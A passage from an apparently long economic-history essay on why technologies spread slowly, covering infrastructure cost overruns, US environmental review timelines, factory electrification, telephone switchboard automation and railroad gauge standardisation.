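The test shows that planners can't count on being rescued, but it doesn't show that the four-fifths of projects that failed it were mistakes. A project with a forecast cost of 100 and forecast benefits of 300 may end up costing 150 and returning 240. It would fail Flyvbjerg's test but still be well worth building. Lavagnon Ika, a scholar of project management, replied in 2018 that Flyvbjerg had attacked a straw man, since Hirschman was describing something that can happen, not a statistical law. But Hirschman had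 too few cases to show how often it happens, and the Sydney Opera House is a poor guide to how more ordinary projects, such as sewage works, will turn out.

### The dispute over baselines

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, disputed Flyvbjerg's figures in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, when engineers may not have finished the design. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that much of the later increase comes from changes in what the client wants, and that overruns are far smaller when measured from the date the client signs a construction contract. They also doubted that his sample was representative and objected to his talk of lying.

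The baseline can greatly change the size of the measured overrun. If a railway has an estimate of £1 billion at the decision to build, a contract price of £1.4 billion and a final cost of £1.5 billion, its overrun is 50 percent measured from the estimate, as Flyvbjerg does, and 7 percent measured from the contract price.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018) that politicians make their decisions using the early cost estimate, so that is the one to check. They said a good forecast should allow for changes of scope, because similar projects nearly always have them. Flyvbjerg had argued in 2002 that his sample probably understated cost overruns, since managers of well-run projects are more willing to release their accounts.

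Flyvbjerg's position is stronger on deployment speed, because a country waiting for a railway has to wait through the redesign too. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are right that a large overrun from an early baseline isn't proof of bad construction or dishonesty, since the project's purpose may have changed.

### Why American highways became more expensive

Neither side can easily identify what changes between the decision and the opening, because tunnels, stadiums and software have so little in common. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, avoided this problem by studying the US Interstate highways. Federal standards made these roads much the same everywhere, and states built them for four decades. Brooks and Liscow digitised what each state spent on new construction, matched that spending to the miles that opened, and compared six-year periods from 1958 to 1993.

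In 2016 dollars, a mile of Interstate highway cost $8.5 million in 1958–63 and about $16 million more by the mid-1980s. The increase hardly changed when Brooks and Liscow allowed for slopes, water, population density and differences between states, which suggests that states had not simply left the hardest miles until last. Construction wages and material prices grew far too little to explain it. Land could not explain it either, since land purchases and preliminary engineering together made up less than 18 percent of spending for much of the period, and that share was falling.

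So states were building more into each mile. The share of mileage with elevated sections was 28 percent higher after 1970, and the roads had more curves. Noise walls, which hardly existed before the early 1970s, became common. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of the increase in spending per mile, perhaps because richer residents wanted better roads or were better at getting what they wanted.

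Brooks and Liscow suggest that a change in the law gave residents that power. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force from 1970, required the federal government to study the environmental effects of major projects. A 1971 Supreme Court decision made it easier to sue agencies over such projects. One leg of Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit, built in the 1960s, met little resistance. The next leg would have split a largely Jewish community, whose activists fought it for decades. The state eventually sank the road below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it and hired a rabbi as a consultant. That leg cost three times as much as the first.

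It is uncertain how much of the national increase came from such opposition. Brooks and Liscow put the contribution of land-use lawsuits at about a quarter in their introduction and at 38 percent in their detailed results, and they call the argument speculative. Their estimate of the effect of income relies on the link between income and cost before 1970, but another of their tests finds no significant link in those years. Wiebe (2025), in a replication also called *Infrastructure costs*, reproduced their results and found them robust. That is good reason to believe that costs rose, but it doesn't settle why.

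### How long environmental reviews take

The environmental impact statement is the most demanding kind of review under NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of them. The median time from the official notice that starts a review to the final statement fell from 3.6 years for those finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Only about 1 percent of NEPA analyses need an environmental impact statement, and the others take much less time.

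These records can serve as a reference class for estimating how long a review will take. Over the whole period, agencies finished 542 of the 1,903 statements (28 percent) within two years, so a developer who allowed two years would have been too optimistic about seven times in ten. Review times also have a long tail, with 15 reviews taking between 13 and 14 years.

SunZia's first statement took about four years, not much longer than the median of 3.2 years for 2010–18. The Council's count leaves out the nineteen months between that statement and the approval, and everything after it. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. SunZia's dates fit that view fairly well, since disputes over the route took more time than writing the first statement. But review also gives opponents a chance to demand changes, as it did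 in Detroit, and the length of the review doesn't reflect the time and money spent meeting those demands.

Congress has tried twice in recent years to shorten the process. In 2023 it set a two-year deadline for impact statements, although agencies can extend it. In December 2026 it passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies about what a review must cover.

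The new act keeps the two-year deadline and gives opponents 150 days to bring many kinds of legal challenge (Down To Earth, *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny*, 2026). The version before the Senate in November also gave federal agencies 90 to 120 days after a review to decide a project's remaining permits, and generally stopped courts from cancelling approvals over faults in the review (Legal 500, *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation*, 2026). Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed the act (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). Senator Heinrich and three others wrote the act.

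It is too early to measure the effect of such rules, but judging by SunZia's dates, a two-year limit could have saved about two years on the first statement, and a 120-day limit more than a year on the approval that followed. Neither limit would have made New Mexico's regulator accept an application without a definite route, or resolved the dispute with the missile range. An agency that has to decide sooner may also be more likely to refuse.

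### Many projects at once

Builders can work on many projects at once, as they did with the American reactors, so a technology doesn't have to spread slowly even if every project runs late. Suppose developers start 100 power lines a year and each takes ten years. After the first decade, 100 lines open every year. If each line takes twenty years instead, the first ones open a decade later, but 100 still open every year from then on. The delay moves the whole S-curve to the right without changing Δt.

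In 1956 officials expected to finish the Interstate highway network in thirteen years, but it took more than forty. Most of the network was in use long before it was finished, because almost every state was building at once and in separate pieces. States opened 54 percent of the miles in the 1960s and another 31 percent in the 1970s.

Late or expensive projects slow a technology's deployment when they compete for the same money, or when one has to wait for another. A budget that built three miles of Interstate in the early 1960s built about one in the mid-1980s. SunZia's 916 turbines could not have sent power to Arizona before the transmission line was ready, however quickly Pattern had installed them.

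## Factory electrification and the cost of replacing old plant

A finished power network can still have few customers, because potential customers may already own equipment that works. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but in 1909 three-quarters of the power for their machinery still came from other sources, mainly steam.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He was trying to explain why productivity was growing slowly despite the spread of computers, and he pointed out that the dynamo, or electric generator, had once been just as disappointing. In his account, the large gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around the electric motor, which they put off while the old factories were still worth running.

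### From one engine to many motors

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how a single steam engine drove all the machines in a factory. The engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, while other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine failed, the whole factory could stop.

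This system also determined the shape of the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the order of the work called for a different layout. Buildings had to be strong enough to support the shafting, and because longer shafts wasted more power, it made sense to stack several floors close to the engine.

The first owners to use electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw on water power from a dam some distance upriver, but the work on the factory floor went on as before.

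In the 1890s some factory owners began to use group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. Group drive let a department switch off its shaft when it had no work, and typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so this saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

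The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without shafts above the machines, owners could arrange them in the order the work was done, move materials with overhead cranes, and put lights and skylights where the belts had been. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories and extend them without stopping production. Group drive had already allowed some new layouts. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive by belt. But with group drive, the machines within each department still had to line up with a shaft.

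In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many had raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

Many engineers understood the advantages of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, two decades before it became common. But each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, whereas machines sharing a motor rarely all needed full power at once. The motors for unit drive therefore often had five to seven times the total capacity of the one motor that could drive the same machines as a group. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines that they had always built for belts. By 1904 several of the largest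 lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used, so Devine relies on textbooks, debates among engineers and the growth of electric utilities. From these he infers that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. David's argument depends on this date, so it rests partly on indirect evidence.

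### Motors came before the productivity gain

The figures for electric drive as a whole are better. In this table, the 1889 share comes from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Everything else comes from Devine, whose productivity figures are based on the economist John Kendrick's estimates.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
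|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929, factories increased their output by 64 percent while using 5 percent fewer hours of labour and only 8 percent more capital. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1 percent a year in US manufacturing for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few booming industries such as car manufacturing can't explain the change.

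The adoption of electric motors can't by itself explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. The electric share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 points in the 1920s, yet total factor productivity grew by only 0.2 percent a year in the 1910s and 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s. If installing motors had been enough, much of the gain should have come ten years earlier. David argues that owners used the motors differently in the 1920s. He found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of "secondary" motors, which drive individual tools and machines.

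### When it pays to replace a working plant

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the fact that replacing serviceable plant didn't pay. This follows from how an owner should treat sunk capital, which is plant already paid for. The money spent on a steam engine is gone whether the owner keeps the engine or not, so only its running cost counts. A replacement has to cover its running cost *and* the cost of buying it:

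replace if: running cost of new plant + capital charge on new plant < running cost of old plant

Suppose a factory's steam engine and shafts cost 100 a year to run. Electric motors would cost 70 a year to run, mostly for purchased power, plus 40 in interest and depreciation. The motors are the better technology, but their total cost is 110, so the owner keeps the steam engine. If cheaper power then cuts the motors' running cost to 55, their total cost falls to 95, and the owner saves money by scrapping the engine. A modest change in the price of power can therefore lead many owners to replace their engines if they are close to the same threshold.

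An owner building a new factory has to buy equipment whichever system they choose. If new steam plant carried a capital charge of 30 a year, steam would cost 130 in total and electric motors 110, so motors would be the better choice even before the price of power fell. Devine found that, in practice, few manufacturers would write off equipment early, and that utilities had more success selling power to firms putting up new buildings.

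A growing industry can adopt a technology faster than a stagnant one, even if nobody scraps old factories early. Suppose an industry has 100 steam-powered factories, three of these wear out each year, and every new factory is electric. If the total number of factories stays the same, 30 percent are electric after ten years. If the total grows by 5 percent a year, there are 163 factories after ten years, of which 93 (57 percent) are electric.

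Growth of this kind fits the 1910s better than the 1920s. David and Wright say that a favourable investment climate in the 1920s let firms build fully electrified plants. But in Devine's figures, the capital stock of US manufacturing grew by 71 percent in the 1910s and by only 8 percent in the 1920s. If firms built many new factories in the 1920s, they must also have retired a lot of old plant, or the new factories must have needed much less capital.

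### How much electricity can explain

A technology that lowers costs has its largest effect on productivity growth after half of its eventual users have adopted it, as David points out. The reason is partly that adoption is fastest at the halfway mark of a logistic curve. Costs are also lower by then, so each further saving is a larger percentage of what remains. If full conversion lowers a factory's unit cost by a fraction s, and a fraction f of factories have converted, average cost is proportional to 1 − sf, and the yearly growth in productivity is:

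g = s × (yearly increase in f) / (1 − sf)

Suppose s is 30 percent, which is generous because 30 percent more output from the same inputs, as in Crocker's reports, lowers unit cost by only 23 percent. If factories convert along the logistic curve fitted earlier to electric drive (Δt of 32 years), conversion adds 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth when 5 percent of factories have converted and 0.8 points when 25 percent have. The effect peaks at about 1.2 points, when 54 percent have converted.

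This is much smaller and smoother than the jump from 0.2 to 5.3 percent. Even if every factory had converted during the 1920s, a 30 percent saving would have added only 3.6 percent a year. Either factories rebuilt in the 1920s gained more than Crocker's early examples did, because they had purpose-built machine tools and better layouts, or something besides electricity contributed.

### Cheaper power and dearer labour

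David and Wright name several other causes, including the price of power. Factories had long avoided buying power by generating their own. In 1909 on-site generators powered 64 percent of factories' motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade, and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, the real price in 1920 was about a fifth of its 1902 level.

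Large steam turbines, longer transmission lines and a change in regulation made much of this possible. Utilities largely moved from the control of city and town governments to that of state regulators. David and Wright argue that this change helped holding companies that ran regional networks raise money from investors. Some utilities also helped customers convert. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

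Industrial wages also rose, and after 1920 they were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to the general price level, than they had been ten years before. Over a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914, but the First World War interrupted immigration and Congress restricted it in the early 1920s. Workers changed jobs less often, and employers became choosier about whom they hired.

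Higher wages can make rebuilding a whole factory worthwhile when cheap power alone cannot, because power is a small part of total cost. Suppose an old factory costs 1,000 a year to run, half of it wages. Rebuilding would cut all running costs by a fifth, to 800, but add 240 a year in capital charges, for a total of 1,040, so the owner waits. If wages then rise by half, the old factory costs 1,250 a year. The rebuilt one costs 1,240, made up of 600 in wages, 400 in other running costs and 240 in capital charges. Rebuilding is now slightly cheaper, although neither the technology nor the price of power has changed.

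David and Wright found that industries with larger gains in output per hour also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. If manufacturers had simply bought more machines to replace expensive workers, output per unit of capital should have fallen most in the industries where output per hour rose most. David and Wright think electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. For example, a factory with a fast, continuous flow of work is easy to disrupt, so it gains more from reliable employees who stay.

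An explanation that depends on immigration law and a world war is hard to apply to another technology. David warned against using the dynamo's diffusion curve to predict how fast computers would spread. He thought the analogy showed only that, around 1990, it was too early to be disappointed with computers.

### Britain and Japan

Comparing countries helps to separate these causes. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a later version of David and Wright's paper, covers Britain and Japan.

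Britain got cheap power later than the United States, partly because of the small local networks that Hughes described. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. Its productivity growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, and output per unit of capital improved in every group of industries. Britain's delayed gain also coincided with electrification, but it was far smaller than America's.

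Real wages in manufacturing, measured against wholesale prices, rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both Britain and the United States from 1913 to 1924, so wage growth doesn't account for the difference. Britain also eventually reached a similar level of electrification, but without a surge as large as America's. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience with high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who were easier to train. Britain was also losing export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the comparison can't show how much any one cause contributed.

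Japan is a better test of the effect of old plant because it had less. Electric motors arrived there before factories had finished mechanising, and many small weaving sheds went directly from hand looms to electric power looms. By 1930 Japanese industry had gone further than American industry in replacing steam. The replacement rule would predict this for a country with fewer steam engines to scrap, although Japan could also copy a technology that others had developed.

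Japanese manufacturing productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year in 1908–20, 4.3 percent in the 1920s and 2.2 percent in the 1930s, a much gentler rise and fall than in the United States. Another set of estimates shows growth slowing in the 1920s, but David and Wright prefer the series that adjusts for hours worked and for how fully factories used their equipment.

### Factories near cheap power gained quickly

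*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest challenge to David's account. It examines whether factories were slow to benefit from electricity because reorganising was hard, or because it was not yet worth much to most of them.

Fiszbein and colleagues used census data on manufacturing industries in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Before long-distance transmission, counties near hydroelectric plants had cheaper electricity, which mattered most to industries that used a lot of power. The researchers measured the gap between these industries and others in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, and compared it with the same gap in counties farther away. This removes the effect of anything that helped every industry in a county, such as a good port, or that helped an industry across the whole country.

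Power-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants were already making larger productivity gains than others by 1900. By 1920 their output per worker had grown about 10 percent more than that of industries that used little power, relative to the same comparison in other counties. Within ten years of electricity's arrival they also had more capital and a different mix of workers, so reorganisation did not have to take decades. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the same long lags as earlier researchers. Electricity therefore seems to have raised productivity quickly where it was cheap, but slowly in the country as a whole.

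This finding fits the replacement rule well, since cheap power makes it worthwhile to scrap an old engine sooner. It fits less well with the idea that manufacturers needed a generation to learn how to use electricity. But a 10 percent relative gain by 1920 is small compared with the 72 percent rise in output per hour during the 1920s. The study shows that some benefits came early, which is consistent with David's view that the largest ones could come only with unit drive.

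### Steam engines and tractors

Steam power took at least as long as electricity to raise productivity. A shorter delay might have been expected if old plant and reorganisation explain the delay for electricity and mattered less for steam. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added very little to productivity growth in Britain before 1830 and contributed most after 1850, some eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

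Steam was slow to raise productivity, more likely because of the engines than because of the need to reorganise factories. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and it took decades of improvement to change that. Devine notes that manufacturers who changed from water to steam kept the same shafts and belts and did not have to redesign the building, so reorganisation is unlikely to explain the delay. Steam also never produced a surge in productivity like that of the 1920s, which shows that a general-purpose technology can bring late gains without a sudden jump.

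Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri made a similar case about American farms in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014). Tractors took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace horses, and economists had often blamed the delay on obstacles such as farmers' lack of information or credit. Manuelli and Seshadri reproduced the slow spread in a model with no such obstacles, in which farmers always choose the cheapest method. Tractors kept getting better, so early ones were often not worth buying. More importantly, horses needed a lot of labour, and they became too expensive only when farm wages rose.

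The tractor study shows that slow adoption alone isn't evidence that people are slow to learn or change. It doesn't prove that farmers faced no obstacles, because a model can match the historical record for the wrong reasons. It also takes the improvement of tractors as given, although the time engineers needed to improve them was part of the delay. Still, like the hydropower study, it supports checking whether a technology was cheaper for most users before asking why they failed to adopt it.

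### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may also be a measurement problem, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also spend on training and redesigning processes. National statistics count a new machine as investment but miss much of this other spending.

Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It then assigns ten of them to plan a new layout and train the others, so production falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the planning and training are valuable. Once the new layout is ready, the ten return to production and the factory makes 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, but the factory is only 20 percent more productive than at the start, and some of that gain is a return on the earlier planning.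 On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to computers. Once they allowed for unmeasured investment connected with hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

The same effect could have exaggerated the contrast between the 1910s and the 1920s. David and Wright list the diversion of resources into new knowledge among the causes of early slowdowns in models of general-purpose technologies, and say that virtually all of them were present in American electrification. But this effect is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year from 1909 to 1929. If it had grown steadily at that rate, factories in 1919 would have had to produce unmeasured investment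 worth more than a quarter of their recorded output. That seems far too much, since most electric motors were probably still driving line shafts that year.

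## Changing one part of a connected system

A factory owner who wanted electric motors could rebuild one factory without changing anyone else's. Replacing a part that many other parts depend on is harder. The American telephone company AT&T did not start replacing its switchboard operators with machines until thirty years after the machine was invented, and then took almost sixty years to finish. Railroads in the American South, by contrast, changed the width of 13,000 miles of track in two days in 1886, after decades of using an incompatible width.

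### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to call, and she plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that made the connection mechanically. A telephone company in La Porte, Indiana, put his system into service in 1892, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019).

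AT&T's Bell System, which served most American telephones, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Price dates Bell's first fully automated office to December 1921. Dial service covered 32 percent of the Bell System by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, switched to dial in June 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital and knew about automatic switching from the start. It owned Western Electric, which made its equipment, so it could have switches built to its own needs. It also had a lot to gain, because by the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States and more than half of its workers were operators.

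AT&T was slow to automate partly because the early switches weren't good enough. It tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. Its engineers ran tests almost continuously from 1907, but the equipment took another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to convert large cities, where it expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

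### An integral task

The rest of the answer, for Feigenbaum and Gross, is that AT&T had built its whole business around the operator. They describe switching as an *integral task*, which is a task connected to so many others that changing how it is done forces changes across the organisation. These are some of the things that had to change with it:

| Part of the business | With operators | With dial |
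|---|---|---|
| Telephone sets | No dial | New sets with a dial |
| Numbers | Callers spoke an exchange name and a number | Callers needed a code they could dial |
| Directories | Listed names and numbers to say aloud | New directories at each conversion |
| Billing | The operator timed calls and wrote tickets | Other workers took over |
| Emergencies and enquiries | The operator answered every call and could help | Separate arrangements for callers who needed help |
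| Staff | Mostly operators | Fewer operators, more maintenance workers, and temporary staff before the change |
| Prices | Operators' wages were the main variable cost | More of the cost was equipment, and regulators had to approve new rates |

Customers also had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations, but some resented doing work that an operator used to do. According to Price, Bell's managers had long shared this objection. They thought of the telephone as a personal service, in which the operator knew her customers, took messages and could summon a doctor.

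Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might leave such a system alone. Each activity, such as billing, combines a task of its own with the shared task of switching. Automating either task lowers the activity's running cost by α/2. Using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by a further β, because the two then fit together. The running cost of an activity is then:

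- 1 − β if both tasks are manual;
- 1 − α/2 if only switching is automatic;
- 1 − α − β if both are automatic.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 with operators, 0.90 if the firm automates only switching, and 0.65 if it automates both tasks. Automating only switching therefore raises the firm's running costs, as it does whenever β is larger than α/2. Automating everything would save 0.20, but a firm with ten activities would have to pay for eleven changes instead of one.

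The model doesn't determine how large β was at AT&T. For that, Feigenbaum and Gross rely on company records, which describe dozens of separate adjustments.

Independent telephone companies found Strowger's automatic switch useful well before AT&T adopted it. Thousands of these companies entered the market after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and by 1915 they had about 400,000 automatic lines while the Bell System had none, according to Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), which cites the historian Kenneth Lipartito. Many early buyers were small rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. A new company in a small town also had fewer established arrangements to undo, which fits the idea that these arrangements held AT&T back.

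### Letters on the dial

Dialling was harder to introduce in large cities than in small towns because of how city telephone companies numbered their lines. They divided the lines among several exchanges, each with fewer than 10,000 lines. A caller asked for the exchange by name and then gave up to four digits, as in "Rector 1987", but callers could not enter a name on a dial that had only the ten digits.

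Longer numbers would have worked mechanically, but telephone companies expected people to forget them. Another proposal was to replace the exchange name with a few arbitrary letters. But callers who still went through an operator needed a name they could say clearly, so the directory would have had to list every line twice.

*Numbering system for automatic telephone exchanges*, a patent application that AT&T's William Blauvelt filed in September 1918, proposed putting letters beside the digits on the dial and printing the entry as "RECtor 1987". A caller with a dial would dial R, E and C and then the four digits, which on the dial in his drawing was the same as dialling 742 1987. A caller without a dial would ask the operator for Rector 1987, as before. Ten dial positions allow 1,000 three-letter combinations, and Blauvelt thought the system could serve a city with several hundred exchanges.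 Smaller cities needed only one or two letters.

According to the magazine Invention & Technology, the number 1 on a telephone dial got no letters because a caller could accidentally send a single pulse by lifting the receiver or knocking the dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross count the letters among the most important changes, and think dial service might not have been feasible without them. The letters let AT&T convert a city one exchange at a time, because customers with and without dials could use the same directory. AT&T also needed switchboards that could pass calls between manual and automatic exchanges.

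It is hard to say how many years the numbering problem delayed the switches. Printing letters on a dial required no new science, so somebody could have proposed it much earlier. But AT&T had little reason to look for a solution until the switches were good enough to use.

### Why small exchanges came last

By the 1920s AT&T had a working switch and a standard procedure for converting exchanges, yet the company needed more than fifty years to convert them all. The Depression slowed the work, and wartime restrictions on copper nearly stopped it, but these interruptions were too short to explain the delay.

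Feigenbaum and Gross attribute it mainly to the size of the remaining exchanges. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is roughly Q²/2. A town with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. If operators cost c for each possible connection and machines cost c′, automation saves about:

(c − c′) × Q²/2

An exchange with a tenth as many subscribers therefore saves a hundredth as much. Suppose the equipment costs the same everywhere and just pays for itself in an exchange with 10,000 subscribers. If its price halves, it pays for itself in exchanges with about 7,100. To do so in an exchange with 1,000, its price would have to fall by 99 percent. That figure is too high, because a small exchange needs less equipment, but even if the cost is proportional to the number of subscribers, the price per subscriber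 would have to fall by 90 percent.

The order in which cities converted fits this explanation. Among the American cities Feigenbaum and Gross studied, 98 percent of the 50 largest in 1910 had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 79 percent of those ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. In 1940 more than two-fifths of Americans lived in rural areas, so AT&T had many small exchanges left to convert. Catalina had only about 2,000 inhabitants when it converted.

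The square law probably exaggerates the cost of manual service, though, because most possible connections are never used. Between 1902 and 1917, when AT&T had no dial exchanges, the number of American telephones rose almost fivefold and the number of calls more than fourfold, but the industry's workforce grew only 3.3-fold. If the cost of operators had risen with the square of the number of telephones, the number of workers per call should have risen, but it fell. These national figures combine small towns with large cities and operators with other staff, so they don't rule out rapidly rising costs in the largest cities.

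The law also doesn't explain why small independent companies automated first. Price points out that the automatic equipment of the time also cost more per customer as a network grew, which favoured small exchanges. The independents might also have had no night service without an automatic switch, so it could have been worth buying even where it saved little labour.

### What happened when a city converted

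To find out how much of the business changed with the switchboard, Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's records and a search of more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the first conversion in 688 cities. They matched these dates to individual census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, because these usually converted all at once. By the 1940 census, 261 of them had converted.

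They compared the change in each city's telephone workforce after conversion with the change over the same years in cities that had not converted. This removes the effects of lasting differences between cities and of events that affected the whole country, such as the Depression. They also adjusted for city size and for differences between states in each year.

Conversion reduced the number of operators by about 36 percent according to the study's regression estimate, although its text gives "nearly 50%". Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries, and the remaining operators were about a year and a half older on average. The number of clerks rose by about 10 percent and the number of electrical engineers by about 14 percent, both from a low base, while the number of electricians fell by about 10 percent. The number of managers also rose, and each was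 responsible for fewer workers.

These results support the view that replacing the switchboard meant reorganising the work around it. They are weaker evidence that the need to reorganise delayed AT&T's start, because the Bell exchanges in the comparison all converted after AT&T had worked out how to do it.

The study also found that cities where more young women had jobs did not convert sooner, so a shortage of workers doesn't explain which cities converted first. Price nevertheless thinks that rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the main reason Bell changed its mind. Both can be true if wages rose everywhere, since that could have persuaded AT&T to begin without affecting the order of cities. In its records, AT&T mentions wages, along with the shortage of operators and the complexity of manual service in large cities.

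Operators had good reason to oppose the change. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that those already in the job were more likely to be in lower-paying work or out of work ten years later, although younger women entering the labour market found other jobs. Newspapers reported the job losses at one exchange after another, and AT&T's executives eventually had to defend them in Congress.

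### Whether monopoly caused the delay

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may have had little reason to hurry. Few of its customers could leave, and because regulators limited its return on capital, it could not keep all the money it saved by cutting costs.

Feigenbaum and Gross reply that this kind of regulation should have encouraged automation. A company allowed to earn a certain return on its capital can ask for higher prices when it invests more, and telephone companies often did raise their rates when they installed dial equipment. A monopoly also has more customers over whom to spread the cost. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research finding that cement plants were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns if they had more competition. The historian Louis Galambos also doubts that monopoly made AT&T slow to innovate. In *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation* (2011), he argues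 that Vail, AT&T's chief executive, reorganised the company in a way that made long-term innovation possible.

Feigenbaum and Gross add that other countries took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so American regulation can't be the only cause of such delays.

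But the British and Australian services were also monopolies, so the comparison can't show how quickly competing companies would have converted. The American independents competed with Bell and advertised automatic service as cheaper and more private. Their early lead suggests competition may have helped, though they also had smaller exchanges and less to reorganise. The argument about regulation is more convincing for the decades after 1919 than before, since AT&T became a regulated monopoly only in 1913.

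### Thirteen thousand miles of track in two days

AT&T could decide for its whole system, but the railroads of the American South were separate companies, and none could solve its problem alone.

The first American railroads were local lines, and each chief engineer chose his own gauge, the distance between the rails. By the Civil War the country had nine regions with different gauges. In the 1850s, moving freight between trains delayed it by a full day at each border between regions. Railroads later used steam hoists to lift each car and change its wheels, but changing a whole train could still take a long time, and cars on mismatched wheels damaged the track and could tip over on curves. By the early 1880s nearly all track outside the South had the standard gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, while most Southern track was 5 feet wide.

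Daniel Gross, who also worked on the telephone study, explains in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2019) why this lasted. Suppose a shipment from the North crosses three Southern railroads, A, B and C, in that order. It has to change gauge once, where it enters A. If only A converts, the change moves to the border between A and B, and the shipment gains nothing. If only B converts, the shipment has to change gauge three times. It travels straight through only if all three convert.

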